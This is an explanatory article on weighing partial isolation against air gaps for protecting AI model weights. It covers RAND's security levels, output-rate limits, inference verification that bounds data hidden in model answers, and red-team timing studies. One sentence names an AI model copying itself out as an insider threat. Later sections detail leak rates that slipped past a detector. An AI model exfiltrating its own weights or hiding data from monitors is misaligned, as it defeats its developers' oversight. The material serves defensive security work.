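# Estimating how much protection partial isolation keeps compared with a full air gap

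## What does it mean to compare partial isolation with an air gap?

An air-gapped computer system has no network connection to less trusted networks, especially the internet. Data can enter or leave only on physical media or with people. Classified military networks and nuclear power plants are familiar examples. A partially isolated system keeps a small number of defined, controlled connections to the outside. Both arrangements are meant to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data, and both also make it harder to tamper with what is inside the system.

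Organisations choose partial isolation because they need something that a connection provides. For example, an AI company's most valuable digital asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, but customers need to reach it over the internet. RAND (2024), a study of weight theft by the American research organisation RAND, treats this need for constant online availability as a limit on how far a company can isolate a commercial model. A company that keeps a connection for this reason gives up some protection, but how much is hard to estimate.

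### Air gaps and the main forms of partial isolation

Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data only by hand, under human control. Shirey's example is a person carrying a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room. Read literally, the definition doesn't rule out a radio link, which needs no physical connection. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, a message to a mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum (an industry body that sets rules for the web's security certificates), quotes a proposal by Ben Wilson to add "or wirelessly". The reading that also excludes wireless links is the useful one here. Even without such links, malicious software can cross the gap on a USB drive, as Microsoft points out in an undated post.

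Partial isolation comes in several forms, which protect against different things. One form, the data diode, is a hardware device that lets data pass in only one direction. *Data Diode*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives "unidirectional gateway" as another name for it, while NIST's *unidirectional gateway* describes such hardware combined with software that copies databases across. In both cases, the hardware has no physical means of sending anything back. MITRE's *Directional Network Link* gives an example from industrial plants, where staff outside a safety system can view its data but cannot alter it.

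A diode's direction determines what it protects. The plant's diode only lets data out, so it guards the safety system against interference but does not keep the system's data secret. A diode that feeds outside data into a classified network prevents secrets from leaving through it, but a malicious file can still come in.

A filtered gateway allows traffic in one or both directions, but inspects it and passes only what its rules permit. The high-grade version, for links to secret networks, is called a cross domain solution. The Australian Signals Directorate (2019), Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, lists transferring fixed-format messages between government and military systems as one use. A message with a few set fields leaves little room to hide anything. Ordinary documents and images leave much more, and the agency acknowledges that a gateway handling complex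 data can narrow hidden channels but is unlikely to eliminate them.

An output-limited enclave is a protected zone whose outgoing line has an output limit, a cap on how much data may leave in a given time. For example, servers in a locked room might hold a model's weights and answer researchers' questions in text, over a line fast enough for the answers but far too slow for the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes such zones, called Weight Enclaves, with the limit enforced in hardware so that it holds even when nobody notices an attempt to exceed it.

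Their design also shows that an organisation can use more than one form. The Weight Enclaves sit within a larger network that has no external connections. Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks", although code enters them and requests and answers cross their boundary. By Shirey's definition, such an enclave is partially isolated from the network around it, and only the surrounding network has an air gap. Anyone comparing estimates from different documents has to check what "air-gapped" covers in each.

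### A theft in three steps

To steal data from a protected system, an attacker has to get in, reach the asset and get the data out. RAND divides the work in much the same way when it describes attackers who reach, gain access to and exfiltrate weights. In the language of attack trees, diagrams that break an attack into subgoals, Shirey would place the steps under an AND-node: the theft succeeds only if every one of them does. The chance of theft is therefore a product:

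p = P(in) × P(reach | in) × P(out | in and reach)

The vertical bar means "given", so each later probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. This matters because how an attacker gets in affects their chance of getting data out. A bribed technician who walks into the building can probably walk out with a drive, but a hacker who came in through a one-way link can't. Multiplying one kind of attacker's chance of getting in by another kind's chance of getting out therefore doesn't give the probability that either will succeed.

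The forms of isolation act on different factors.

| Form of isolation | Getting in | Reaching the asset | Getting the data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Falls: only media, people and supplied equipment remain | May fall, because the attacker cannot steer software from outside | Falls: data must leave on media, with people or by a hidden signal |
| Data diode pointing outward | Falls | May fall, for the same reason | Hardly changes |
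| Data diode pointing inward | Hardly changes | May fall, because the attacker sees no replies | Falls |
| Filtered gateway | Falls, as far as the filter catches malicious content | Hardly changes | Falls, though hidden channels remain |
| Output limit alone | No change | No change | Falls, if the asset is large |

In an invented example, an attacker is certain to get into an open system, has a 0.8 chance of reaching the asset, and is then certain to get the data out. The chance of theft is 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. An output limit that cuts the chance of getting the data out to 0.625 lowers the chance of theft to 0.5. An air gap that halves both the chance of getting in and the chance of getting the data out lowers it to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. A filtered gateway that cuts those same two chances to about 0.79 each also gives roughly 0.5, so quite different defences can result in the same overall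 chance of theft.

The product also explains why the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) requires cross domain solutions to keep the inward and outward paths apart, with independent checks on each. One threat the Directorate describes is an outsider who sends malicious software into the protected network to leak data along the return path. If one device handles both directions, a single flaw in it may open both paths at once, and the last factor rises back towards 1. The Directorate also recommends diodes because they make it harder to break in and remove data by the same route.

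### Protection retained

Write p_open for the chance of theft with ordinary network connections, p_partial for the chance under partial isolation and p_airgap for the chance behind an air gap. Protection retained is the share of the air gap's reduction in risk that partial isolation also achieves:

protection retained = (p_open − p_partial) / (p_open − p_airgap)

The ratio is an aid to discussion, not an industry standard. It makes sense only if everything apart from the network connection stays the same in all three cases, including the guards, staff vetting and monitoring. Real proposals rarely change only the network connection. Thiergart and colleagues, for example, combine their air gap with shielded buildings, background checks and new chip designs, so we can learn little about the air gap alone by comparing a site built to their plan with an ordinary one.

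If the risk is 0.8 for the open system, 0.5 for the partially isolated one and 0.2 for the air-gapped one, the air gap removes 0.6 of risk and partial isolation removes 0.3, so partial isolation retains half the protection. With risks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, it again retains half (0.1 out of 0.2), but the two estimates differ greatly in reliability.

Suppose the estimate of p_partial is off by up to 0.05, which would be a very small error in estimating a spy agency's chance of success. If the estimates of p_open, p_partial and p_airgap are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, protection retained is then between 42% and 58%. If they are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, it is between 25% and 75%. The second range is wider because an error in p_partial changes the ratio by that error divided by (p_open − p_airgap), which is small when an air gap itself helps little. If all three estimates in the second case may be off by up to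 0.05, protection retained can be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Strong attackers are likely to produce that pattern because they can get in by routes that network design doesn't affect. Suppose an attacker has a 0.7 chance of stealing the data through bribery, burglary or tampered equipment, however the network is designed. A separate attempt over the network has a 2/3 chance of succeeding against the open system, a 1/3 chance under partial isolation and no chance across the air gap. If the two attempts are independent, the attacker's total chance of success is 0.9 against the open system, 0.8 under partial isolation and 0.7 with the air gap.

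A partial remedy is to estimate the network attempt by itself. The 0.7 cancels out of the ratio, so the answer is still one half. An error of 0.05 in the one-in-three figure then moves the answer by 7.5 percentage points instead of 25. This assumes the network attempt and bribery are independent, but an attacker who finds the network closed will presumably put more effort into bribery, which would change the 0.7.

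The ratio can also fall outside the range from 0 to 100%. Microsoft, which has an interest in the matter because it sells cloud services, argues that systems cut off from the internet also miss security updates. If that harm were large enough, partial isolation could protect better than the air gap, and protection retained would exceed 100%. If the air gap changes nothing, the divisor is zero and the ratio is undefined. For these reasons, and because the ratio doesn't show how large the reductions are, an estimate should always give the three probabilities alongside it.

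### Attackers and defences on RAND's scales

Each of these probabilities is meaningful only for a specified attacker. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the class with the same number. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses both scales unchanged. The figures below are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

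| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical operation | Matching level of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Amateur attempt | SL1: can likely thwart it |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Opportunistic professional attack | SL2: can likely thwart most |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders with far fewer resources | $1 million | Criminal syndicate, industrial spy, disgruntled employee | SL3: can likely thwart it |
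| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Standard operation by a leading state agency | SL4: can likely thwart most |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | SL5: could plausibly thwart most |

Thiergart and colleagues keep RAND's description of the top class, OC5: operations comparable to those of about 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known, working for years with up to $1 billion and state infrastructure and access that took decades to build. OC5 has ten times the staff of OC4 and a hundred times the budget.

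The classes describe operations, not countries. According to RAND, the top states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they prioritize most. An attack by the same intelligence service can therefore fall into either class, depending on how badly the service wants the weights.

The security levels don't include probabilities. "Likely" could mean 60% or 95%, and the SL5 wording is weaker, covering only what someone could plausibly claim. Shirey cites a warning that assurance levels, another kind of security ranking, express a degree of confidence because nobody can know exactly how secure a system is. The same warning applies to security levels. A site's SL rating does not give a value for p_airgap or p_partial. RAND does score the feasibility of individual attack techniques, but those scores are not probabilities of a complete theft either.

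The scales are nonetheless becoming the common vocabulary. NIST (2026) scheduled talks on an SL3 standard from RAND and on the SL5 standard for a July 2026 workshop on the security of AI data centres. The non-profit SL5 Task Force, which drafted the SL5 standard, still describes it as preliminary.

### What an estimate has to fix

An analyst must specify the attacker, among other things, and the OC scale only partly does this. It puts insiders in the same class as criminal gangs, though an employee with legitimate access is already on the network. Thiergart and colleagues add another kind of insider, an AI model that tries to copy itself out. Keeping outsiders off the network does nothing against either insider, so the analyst must estimate their chances of reaching the asset and getting it out.

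The comparison depends just as much on which asset is being protected. Output limits protect model weights because the weights are huge. Thiergart and colleagues explicitly assume that the model is much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the techniques used to train the model, by contrast, can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An enclave that retains most of an air gap's protection for the weights may therefore retain almost none for a training method that can be described in a paragraph.

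Protection retained also depends on the period the estimate covers. RAND asked its experts about a single operation and warned that many attempts together have a higher chance of success. Repeated attempts can also change the proportion of protection retained. Suppose one attempt has a 5% chance of success against the open system, 3% under partial isolation and 2% across the air gap. Protection retained is two thirds. After 100 independent attempts, made by every attacker in the class over some years, the chances of at least one theft are about 99%, 95% and 87%, and protection retained has dropped to one third. An estimate "per attack" and an estimate "by 2030" can therefore differ this much even if both are based on the same view of the defences.

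Finally, the analyst has to say what counts as success for the attacker. RAND studied only theft and left out sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, so an attacker who corrupts the model or shuts it down also succeeds. A saboteur doesn't need to get data out, so the last factor drops out of the product. In the invented example above, the output limit kept half of the air gap's protection against theft. It keeps none against sabotage, because the product is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 for both the open system and the output-limited one, compared with 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the air-gapped one.

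## How long would it take to carry the data out?

The last factor in the product, the chance of getting the data out, is the easiest of the three to put numbers on, at least for something as large as model weights. An output limit doesn't stop an attacker who has already reached the weights. It slows the theft down, and anyone who knows the size of the file and the speed of the line can work out by how much:

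time to exfiltrate = useful size of the asset / permitted rate

The size to use in this estimate is the smallest amount of data worth stealing. A line at 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, moves one terabyte (1 TB, or 1,000 GB) in a little over 13 minutes. At 10 megabits per second, a thousand times slower, the same transfer takes more than nine days.

### Detection and response

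A slow theft fails only if somebody notices and stops it in time, or if the data lose their value first. The security writer Winn Schwartau made time the basis of a general approach to defence, which Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, presented as a set of models and formulas for practitioners. In a later magazine article, Schwartau states the condition for a secure system as

P > D + R

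where P is the time for which the protection holds, D the time to detect the attack and R the time to react to it. The example is a jewellery shop. The window gives no protection, so P is zero. The alarm goes off within a second and the police need two minutes, which leaves the robbers 121 seconds. For a computer network, Schwartau allows 10 seconds to detect an intrusion, two minutes to notify someone, five minutes for that person to reach a keyboard and two minutes to fix the problem. The intruder has 9 minutes and 10 seconds.

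Schwartau thought nobody could measure P for firewalls and similar defences, and advised setting it to zero. Output limits are an exception, because as long as the limit holds, P is at least the time needed to exfiltrate the data, which is the amount of data divided by the maximum rate. In 9 minutes and 10 seconds, an intruder could take about 690 GB over the 10-gigabit line, but only about 61 KB over a line capped at 400 KB per hour.

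Nine minutes is optimistic for a skilled intruder, who may go unnoticed for months. An organisation that doubts it would notice an intruder quickly can instead limit the line's rate to less than the useful size divided by D + R. If detection and response together might take 90 days, and 100 GB would be worth stealing, the line must carry less than about 1.1 GB per day, or 13 KB per second.

### How much of the model does a thief need?

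RAND advises organisations to assume that the useful size of the data is at least ten times smaller than the file on disk, and preferably to discount it further. The formula should use this smaller size.

A thief might not need to send all of a model's data, for two reasons. First, developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, but a copy that keeps only 4 bits of each still performs decently, so a thief who rounds the weights first has a quarter as much to send. Second, many large models are mixtures of experts, networks divided into parts, only some of which process any given piece of text. RAND suggests that a portion of such a model, perhaps 25%, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. If both reductions were available in full, they would shrink 1 TB to 62.5 GB. RAND also expects people to discover further reductions.

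It is unclear how much less than the full model an attacker could usefully steal. RAND doubts that 1% of a model's weights would be much use to anyone, but warns that this view may change. It also acknowledges that limiting the output rate might stop being a workable defence if much smaller models became dangerous. The tenfold discount, which counts a 1 TB model as 100 GB of useful data, is a planning margin rather than a measurement.

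### RAND's limits in years and months

RAND suggests different output limits at different security levels. At SL3, the limit applies only to a server where authorised researchers may run any code on the weights. RAND's example is to keep the server's total output below 1% of the weights' size per year, possibly by using a line capped at 400 KB per hour. At SL4, hardware enforces the limit on every continuous connection between the protected zone and the outside. RAND's example is 5% of the weights' size per year, but it says that setting the threshold accurately needs more research. At SL5, at most 50 GB per month may leave the completely isolated network by any route, including drives and paper.

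| Limit | Output per year | Time for all of a 1 TB model | Time for 100 GB of useful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 example: 400 KB per hour | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 28 years |
| SL3 ceiling: 1% per year | 10 GB | 100 years | 10 years |
| SL4: 5% per year | 50 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5: 50 GB per month | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |

The percentages here refer to the full 1 TB. If an organisation applied the discount first and allowed out 5% of 100 GB per year, or 5 GB, carrying out the 100 GB would again take 20 years.

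RAND converts the first figure incorrectly. It writes that researchers on the 400 KB per hour line could read no more than about 100 bits per second, but 400,000 bytes times 8 bits, divided by 3,600 seconds, is about 890 bits per second. RAND probably confused bits with bytes, since the line carries about 111 bytes per second. At 100 bits per second, stealing 1 TB would seem to take more than 2,500 years instead of 285.

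A second SL3 suggestion doesn't fit the 1% ceiling either. RAND proposes a quota of 1 GB of output per month for each approved researcher, with a hard limit on the number of accounts, for example 50. One researcher using the full quota would remove 12 GB per year, or 1.2% of a 1 TB model. Fifty would remove 600 GB per year, or 60%. The quotas are still useful against a lone insider, who would need more than eight years to collect 100 GB. They are much weaker against an intruder who controls all the accounts or the software that tracks their usage.

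In the table, SL5 allows twelve times as much output as SL4, even though it is the highest level. But SL5 includes all the SL4 controls, so the 5% cap still applies to continuous connections, and the limit of 50 GB per month covers everything that leaves, including discs and documents. RAND expects removals to be rare, and several people must review and approve each one. Each device used should hold at most 1% of the weights, or 10 GB for a 1 TB model, so a thief would have to get at least ten devices past the reviewers to remove 100 GB. SL5's monthly limit therefore relies mainly on the reviewers, and the formula can't estimate how often someone will deceive them. Because the limit is fixed, it becomes stricter relative to the size of the weights as models grow. For a model larger than 12 TB, 50 GB per month is less than 5% of the weights per year.

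In RAND's classes of attack, an OC4 operation lasts about a year, so it would run out of time if a limit made the transfer take two years. An OC5 operation lasts several years, so it would have time to finish.

### Turning a time into a probability

To estimate how much protection remains, an analyst has to convert these times into a chance of getting the data out, which requires estimating how long a leak would last before somebody stopped it. Suppose defenders are equally likely to stop it in any given month, and take six months on average. The chance that a leak survives for T months is then e^(−T/6). Moving 100 GB under the SL4 limit would take 24 months, and a leak has about a 2% chance of lasting that long, compared with 72% for a leak that needs only two months. If defenders take three years on average, because the attacker is very good at hiding, the chances rise to 51% and 95%.

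So a sixfold change in the assumed detection time moves the SL4 figure from 2% to 51%. The result is only as accurate as the estimate of D + R. Red-team exercises can measure this sum, but it is least certain for the strongest attackers.

The simple formula also makes some assumptions that favour the defender:

- It treats each theft as starting from nothing. Defenders who cut off a leak halfway don't get the first half back, and if the model stays in use, a second intrusion can collect the rest.
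- It assumes one protected copy. RAND allows an organisation to have several protected zones, each with its own copy of the weights, and the SL4 cap applies to each zone. An attacker inside ten of them could collect 50% of a 1 TB model per year, and 100 GB in about ten weeks.
- It ignores theft by hand, which is just as quick however slow the line is.

Theft by hand affects air-gapped systems too. One of RAND's options for SL3 is an isolated room in which researchers may work on the weights freely, on the assumption that people can't carry much out in their heads or on paper. RAND warns that it may become harder over time to make sure nobody in the room has a digital device on them. Removing the cable doesn't necessarily stop all electronic leaks either. Most laboratory demonstrations of hidden signals across an air gap have run at between about one bit and a few thousand bits per second,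 a range that includes the 890 bits per second of RAND's slowest line. An enclave with a line that slow may therefore protect weights against bulk theft over the wire almost as well as an air gap does. It offers less protection against incoming attacks, because researchers must be able to send it code.

This protection depends on the asset being large. At 890 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key can be sent out in about 0.3 seconds. Keys matter because organisations encrypt weights when they store or move them. Thiergart and colleagues, for example, require transfers too big for an enclave's outgoing line to travel on encrypted physical media. A thief who has copied such a drive needs only the 32-byte key, and no practical output limit would protect it.

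### The dispute over output limits

The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful for preventing theft and thought they would do little harm to legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. RAND doesn't report how many took each side.

The two sides may disagree partly because they picture different systems. A research server can return a few results and keep the bulky data inside, while a commercial service exists to send text out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 TB of outgoing text per day as an example. That is 365 TB per year, or 7,300 times what the SL4 cap would allow for a 1 TB model. With a cap high enough for that service, a thief who could use the full allowance could take the model in a day. The sceptics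 are right about such a system, and the arithmetic in the table supports the enthusiasts only where the legitimate output is small.

In May 2025, the AI company Anthropic announced that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in place, which restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold its model weights. At that stage, the controls worked partly by detecting unusual bandwidth use that could indicate theft, so that security systems could block the traffic. The company hoped eventually to set limits low enough that stealing the weights before detection would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had compromised much of its systems. This goal amounts to meeting Schwartau's condition, but Anthropic did not claim to have met it, and the announcement includes no data rates or detection times to check it against. Anthropic added that the work had forced it to learn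 how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved detection and response.

Anthropic also did not design those safeguards for the strongest attackers. The security standard reproduced in Anthropic's accompanying report covers criminal groups, corporate spies and untargeted state campaigns. It excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, and insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights.

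The 2026 SL5 standard goes further in principle by requiring a hardware cap on bandwidth, but Thiergart and colleagues give no number for it. They want each organisation to calibrate the cap to its model's size and its attackers, so that theft would take longer than the minimum acceptable time, which they don't define either. The standard lists the specific bandwidth thresholds under *Open Questions*.

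Thiergart and colleagues explain how an organisation could manage with a low cap. It could put the systems that need the most data inside the enclave, remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave, or send out summaries instead of full results. The cap would most affect training a model across several sites, because the sites normally have to exchange large amounts of data. Under the standard, anything above the cap would have to travel on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training might become infeasible.

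### Checking the answers of an open service

A company whose service has to send out a terabyte a day can keep the line fast and instead slow a thief by limiting how much hidden data the traffic can carry. Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the server that runs the model and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Their defence, inference verification, relies on a model's answers being nearly reproducible.

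A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and picks each token using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The company logs the prompt, the answer and the seed. A separate, trusted server then reruns a random sample of the logged requests and checks whether each token is one the model should have produced. Even an uncompromised server's output doesn't always match the rerun, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In the experiments, this left the next token uncertain at only about 2% of positions. To go unnoticed, an attacker has to hide the data in the choice of tokens at those positions.

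This gives an upper limit on the leak without assuming a particular hiding method. If the checker would accept k different tokens at some position, the attacker's choice among them conveys at most log₂ k bits, which is zero for one token, one for two and three for eight. Adding these limits over all positions gives the most data an answer could smuggle out.

Rinberg and colleagues measured this limit on four openly available models, using 500 prompts from a public collection of chats and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, with 30 billion weights, the checker left an attacker less than 0.5% of the original capacity, which slows exfiltration by a factor of more than 200. In their example of a 1 TB model and 1 TB of traffic per day, the time to exfiltrate the model rises from about one day to more than 200 days. The paper reports the false alarm rate inconsistently, as below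 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, and the difference is important for a service that produces billions of tokens a day.

The 200 days also assume that the thief needs the full terabyte. With RAND's discount, the thief needs only 100 GB, which would take 20 days to carry out at 5 GB per day (0.5% of the traffic). This is a worst case, since a real attacker probably couldn't use all the capacity that the checker leaves. A 200-fold slowdown is a large gain, but 20 days is still far short of RAND's two years at SL4 because the original line is very fast.

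The limit also holds only if the checking server and the logs are trustworthy, the attacker can't predict which answers the company will check, and there is no other way to get data out, such as hiding signals in the timing of the answers. An attacker who has taken over the main servers may well try to take over the checking server too, so Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the checking server largely air-gapped.

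Limiting a leak is also different from detecting one. In a follow-up study, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) turned the earlier rule for classifying tokens into an alarm that goes off at the first token in the most suspicious class. Against an attacker who couldn't see the seed, the alarm missed every simulated attack and went off on every stream of honest traffic, on all four models tested. Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, so this result counts against one simple way of using their classifier but doesn't affect their limit on capacity.

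The new study's own test combines weak evidence across many answers. It is designed to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, provided the traffic resembles the honest sample used to calibrate it. When the attacker didn't have the seed, the test detected every attack, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Attackers who knew the seed were harder to detect. The test caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token in every run on one model, typically after 85 answers, but on another model it missed a slightly faster leak of 0.030 bits per token through all 250 answers in every run.

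The second leak would still be slow if it stayed hidden across a whole service, which the experiment didn't test. A terabyte of text is roughly 250 billion tokens, so at 0.030 bits per token, a service sending a terabyte per day would leak just under 1 GB per day, and a thief would need about three and a half months to take 100 GB. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such low rates may slow the theft of weights enough, but don't protect small secrets. A 256-bit key would take about 8,400 tokens, or some thirty answers of the length used in the experiment.

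## What do red-team exercises measure?

An output limit matters only once an attacker has reached the data. To find out how hard the earlier steps are, an organisation can use a red team, a group hired or assigned to attack the system. The team gets a goal, such as copying a particular file, along with a time limit and some rules. If somebody keeps a good log, it will show when the team first got in, when it reached the asset, when it got the data out, and when the defenders noticed.

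Suppose a team gets in after 20 hours, reaches the file after 50 and has it outside after 52. The defenders notice after 60 hours, eight hours too late. Getting in took 20 hours, reaching the file another 30 and removing it 2, and these steps correspond to the three factors in the chance of theft. If the organisation then installs a data diode that only lets data in, removing the file should take longer, while the time to get in should barely change. The 52-hour total alone doesn't show which step a new defence has slowed.

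Many red-team exercises don't test whether an attacker can get into the network. The organisation gives the team an account or a machine inside it, assuming that a real attacker would eventually get one, to avoid waiting for the team to break in. This is sensible for testing internal defences, but it misses much of the protection an air gap provides, which comes from making it harder to get in.

### Effort instead of clock time

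Hours are easy to log but hard to interpret. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) wanted to measure security as engineers measure reliability, by the probability that a system gets through a given amount of use without failing. The US government's Orange Book ratings, used at the time, described which safeguards a system had, but nobody could work out from them how well it would hold up under attack.

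Clock time turned out to be a poor substitute for "use". A system that nobody attacks can run for decades without a breach. An attacker can practise for months on a copy and then need only minutes on the real thing. A bribe takes hardly any time at all, and its chance of success depends on its size. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replaced time with effort, a mixture of money, hours, skill and experience, and defined a security function:

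R(e) = P(E > e)

Here E is the effort the next breach will take, and R(e) is the chance that the system withstands an attacker who applies effort e. An exercise in which the red team breaches the system gives one observed value of E.

The simplest form for this function is R(e) = exp(−λe), where λ is a constant rate of success. It implies that a team that has worked for a week without success is as likely to succeed in the next hour as it was in the first. Littlewood and colleagues saw reasons to doubt that the rate is constant. Attackers try their best ideas first, which should lower the rate over time, but they also learn about the system, which should raise it. The two effects might cancel out. Littlewood and colleagues also asked whether R(e) ever reaches zero, since some systems might resist some attackers however much effort they make.

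They proposed settling such questions by having "tame" attackers target a real system, and researchers soon did this. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) described two experiments on how to measure effort and reward. *Security intrusion process* (1997) described another, in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while the researchers continuously recorded what the students did.

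*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) concludes from experiments of this kind that an attack has three phases. Attackers rarely succeed in the first phase, while they are still learning. They succeed much more often in the second, standard phase, and success becomes rare again in the final, innovative phase. Times between breaches in the standard phase followed the exponential pattern, which gives some support for a constant rate in that phase. This finding is of limited use for studying isolation, because if a separated network defeats the standard methods, nearly all of the attacker's work falls in the other two phases, where breaches are few and the pattern is unknown.

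### A formula for time to compromise

Exercises are expensive, so analysts have also tried to calculate the time. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, did so at Idaho National Laboratory for the computers that run industrial plants. Their formula gives the expected number of days an attacker needs to take over one component that they can already reach over the network:

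T = t₁P₁ + t₂(1 − P₁)(1 − u) + t₃u(1 − P₁)

The three terms cover three situations. With probability P₁, the attacker already has a working tool for one of the component's known vulnerabilities and needs t₁, or one day. Otherwise, the attacker tries to find or write a tool. Each attempt takes 5.8 days, and t₂ is the expected total time. With probability u, none of the known vulnerabilities is usable at the attacker's skill level, and the attacker must wait for a new vulnerability or discover one, which takes t₃.

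McQueen and colleagues' assumptions make P₁ about 0.6 for an expert facing a component with 19 known vulnerabilities. They also assume that an expert can use every known vulnerability, so u is zero and T = 1 × 0.6 + 5.8 × 0.4, or about 2.9 days. With no known vulnerabilities, only the formula's last term remains. New vulnerabilities appear every 30.4 days on average, and the attacker typically arrives halfway through that interval, so the average wait is 15.2 days. The tool takes another 5.8 days, for a total of 21 days.

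The case study covered a small control system that its owners had tested, improved and tested again. The improvements cut the number of serious vulnerabilities that a scanner could find by 86%, from 154 to 21. But the most exposed component, which an attacker would go through, still had 11 of its 19 known vulnerabilities.

| Attacker's skill | Before (19 known) | After (11 known) | If none were known |
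|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55.5 days | 79.1 days | 193.4 days |
| Beginner | 13.2 days | 15.2 days | 92.0 days |
| Intermediate | 6.5 days | 7.6 days | 45.9 days |
| Expert | 2.9 days | 3.8 days | 21.0 days |

The work bought less than one extra day against an expert. (The paper's text puts the gain at 13% to 30%, depending on skill, but these figures give 15% to 43%.)

McQueen and colleagues say that most of the inputs are guesses. They chose the one-day figure "somewhat arbitrarily", partly because they couldn't tell whether the four hours reported for pairs of amateurs in Jonsson's experiments was time per person or the pair's total. They relied on one expert's opinion of 20 vulnerabilities to estimate what share each class of attacker could use. They also assumed that attack tools were spread evenly over all known vulnerabilities, which they call incorrect, and they had not validated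 the model's results. The figures for how fast tools and vulnerabilities appear are more than twenty years old. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt, in *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities*, have since updated the model for industrial systems.

Even with perfect inputs, the formula would cover only one side of a comparison with an air gap. An analyst can treat a gateway as a component and estimate that one with no known vulnerabilities would hold the 2005 expert for three weeks. An air gap leaves the attacker no component to reach, so the formula doesn't apply. An analyst also can't simply add the times for two gateways in a row. If both run the same software, the tool that opened the first will probably open the second, and the model ignores such dependencies.

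### The same network with and without barriers

A paired test avoids many of these assumptions by having the same team attack the same network twice, with only the separation changed. One public example is *Efficacy of Micro-Segmentation* (2020), by the American security-testing firm Bishop Fox. The customer was Illumio, which sells micro-segmentation software. This software lets each machine on a network make only the connections that a central policy allows. Illumio wanted numbers to set its product apart from competitors, so it had a commercial interest in a large effect.

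Illumio built a network of about 100 rented cloud servers and hid fake personal records in one of the databases. The testers had to find the records, starting from a server that anyone could reach from the internet. They knew that the first network was flat, meaning every machine could connect to every other, but they didn't know what rules applied in later rounds. Illumio destroyed and rebuilt the network after each round so the testers couldn't reuse old addresses.

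| Separation | Machines | Time to reach the records | Blocked connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (flat network) | 100 | 0.5 hours | 0 |
| Production apart from development | 100 | 1.5 hours | 16,902 |
| Each application apart | 100 | 2.25 hours | 64,033 |
| Each layer of each application apart | 100 | 4.75 hours | 181,772 |
| Each application apart | 500 | 4.25 hours | 123,068 |
| Each application apart | 1,000 | 1 hour 51 minutes (reported as 11 hours) | 185,233 |

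Tighter separation slowed the attack, and the strictest policy lengthened it from half an hour to 4.75 hours, or 9.5 times as long. Bishop Fox describes this as 950% more time, but the increase is 850%.

The half hour is a questionable baseline because it comes from the team's second run on the flat network. The first run took four hours because the testers didn't yet know what they were looking for. Compared with that run, the strictest policy would have lengthened the attack by only 19%. Bishop Fox was right to repeat the run, but the team already knew the flat network by then, whereas it met each segmented layout for the first time. Learning alone cut the attack time by a factor of eight, which is almost as large as the whole effect under study, and the team ran each of the other 100-machine layouts only once.

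The largest publicized figure is even weaker evidence. Illumio (2020) announced that micro-segmentation slows attackers "by up to 22X", which compares 11 hours on a segmented network of 1,000 machines with half an hour on a flat network of 100. Nobody timed a flat network of 1,000 machines. The testers ran their scans of the large network in parallel and finished in under two hours, and Bishop Fox got the 11 hours by adding up the scan times as if the scans had run one after another. In elapsed time, the team got through the 1,000 machines faster than it had got through 100 under the same policy. The sum is a fair measure of the effort involved, but elapsed time determines how long a defender has to respond.

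The design also means that the times measure only the middle factor, reaching the asset. The testers didn't have to break in from outside or smuggle anything out, and they never had to steal a password, because every machine accepted the same login with full administrator rights. Nobody was trying to catch the team either. MJ Keith, a principal at Bishop Fox, says in the firm's *Developing a New Methodology for Illumio to Measure the Power of Micro-Segmentation* that there were "no alarms to avoid setting off". Under the strictest policy, the network blocked 97% of the team's connections, and a defender watching for blocked connections might have stopped the attack long before the 4.75 hours were up.

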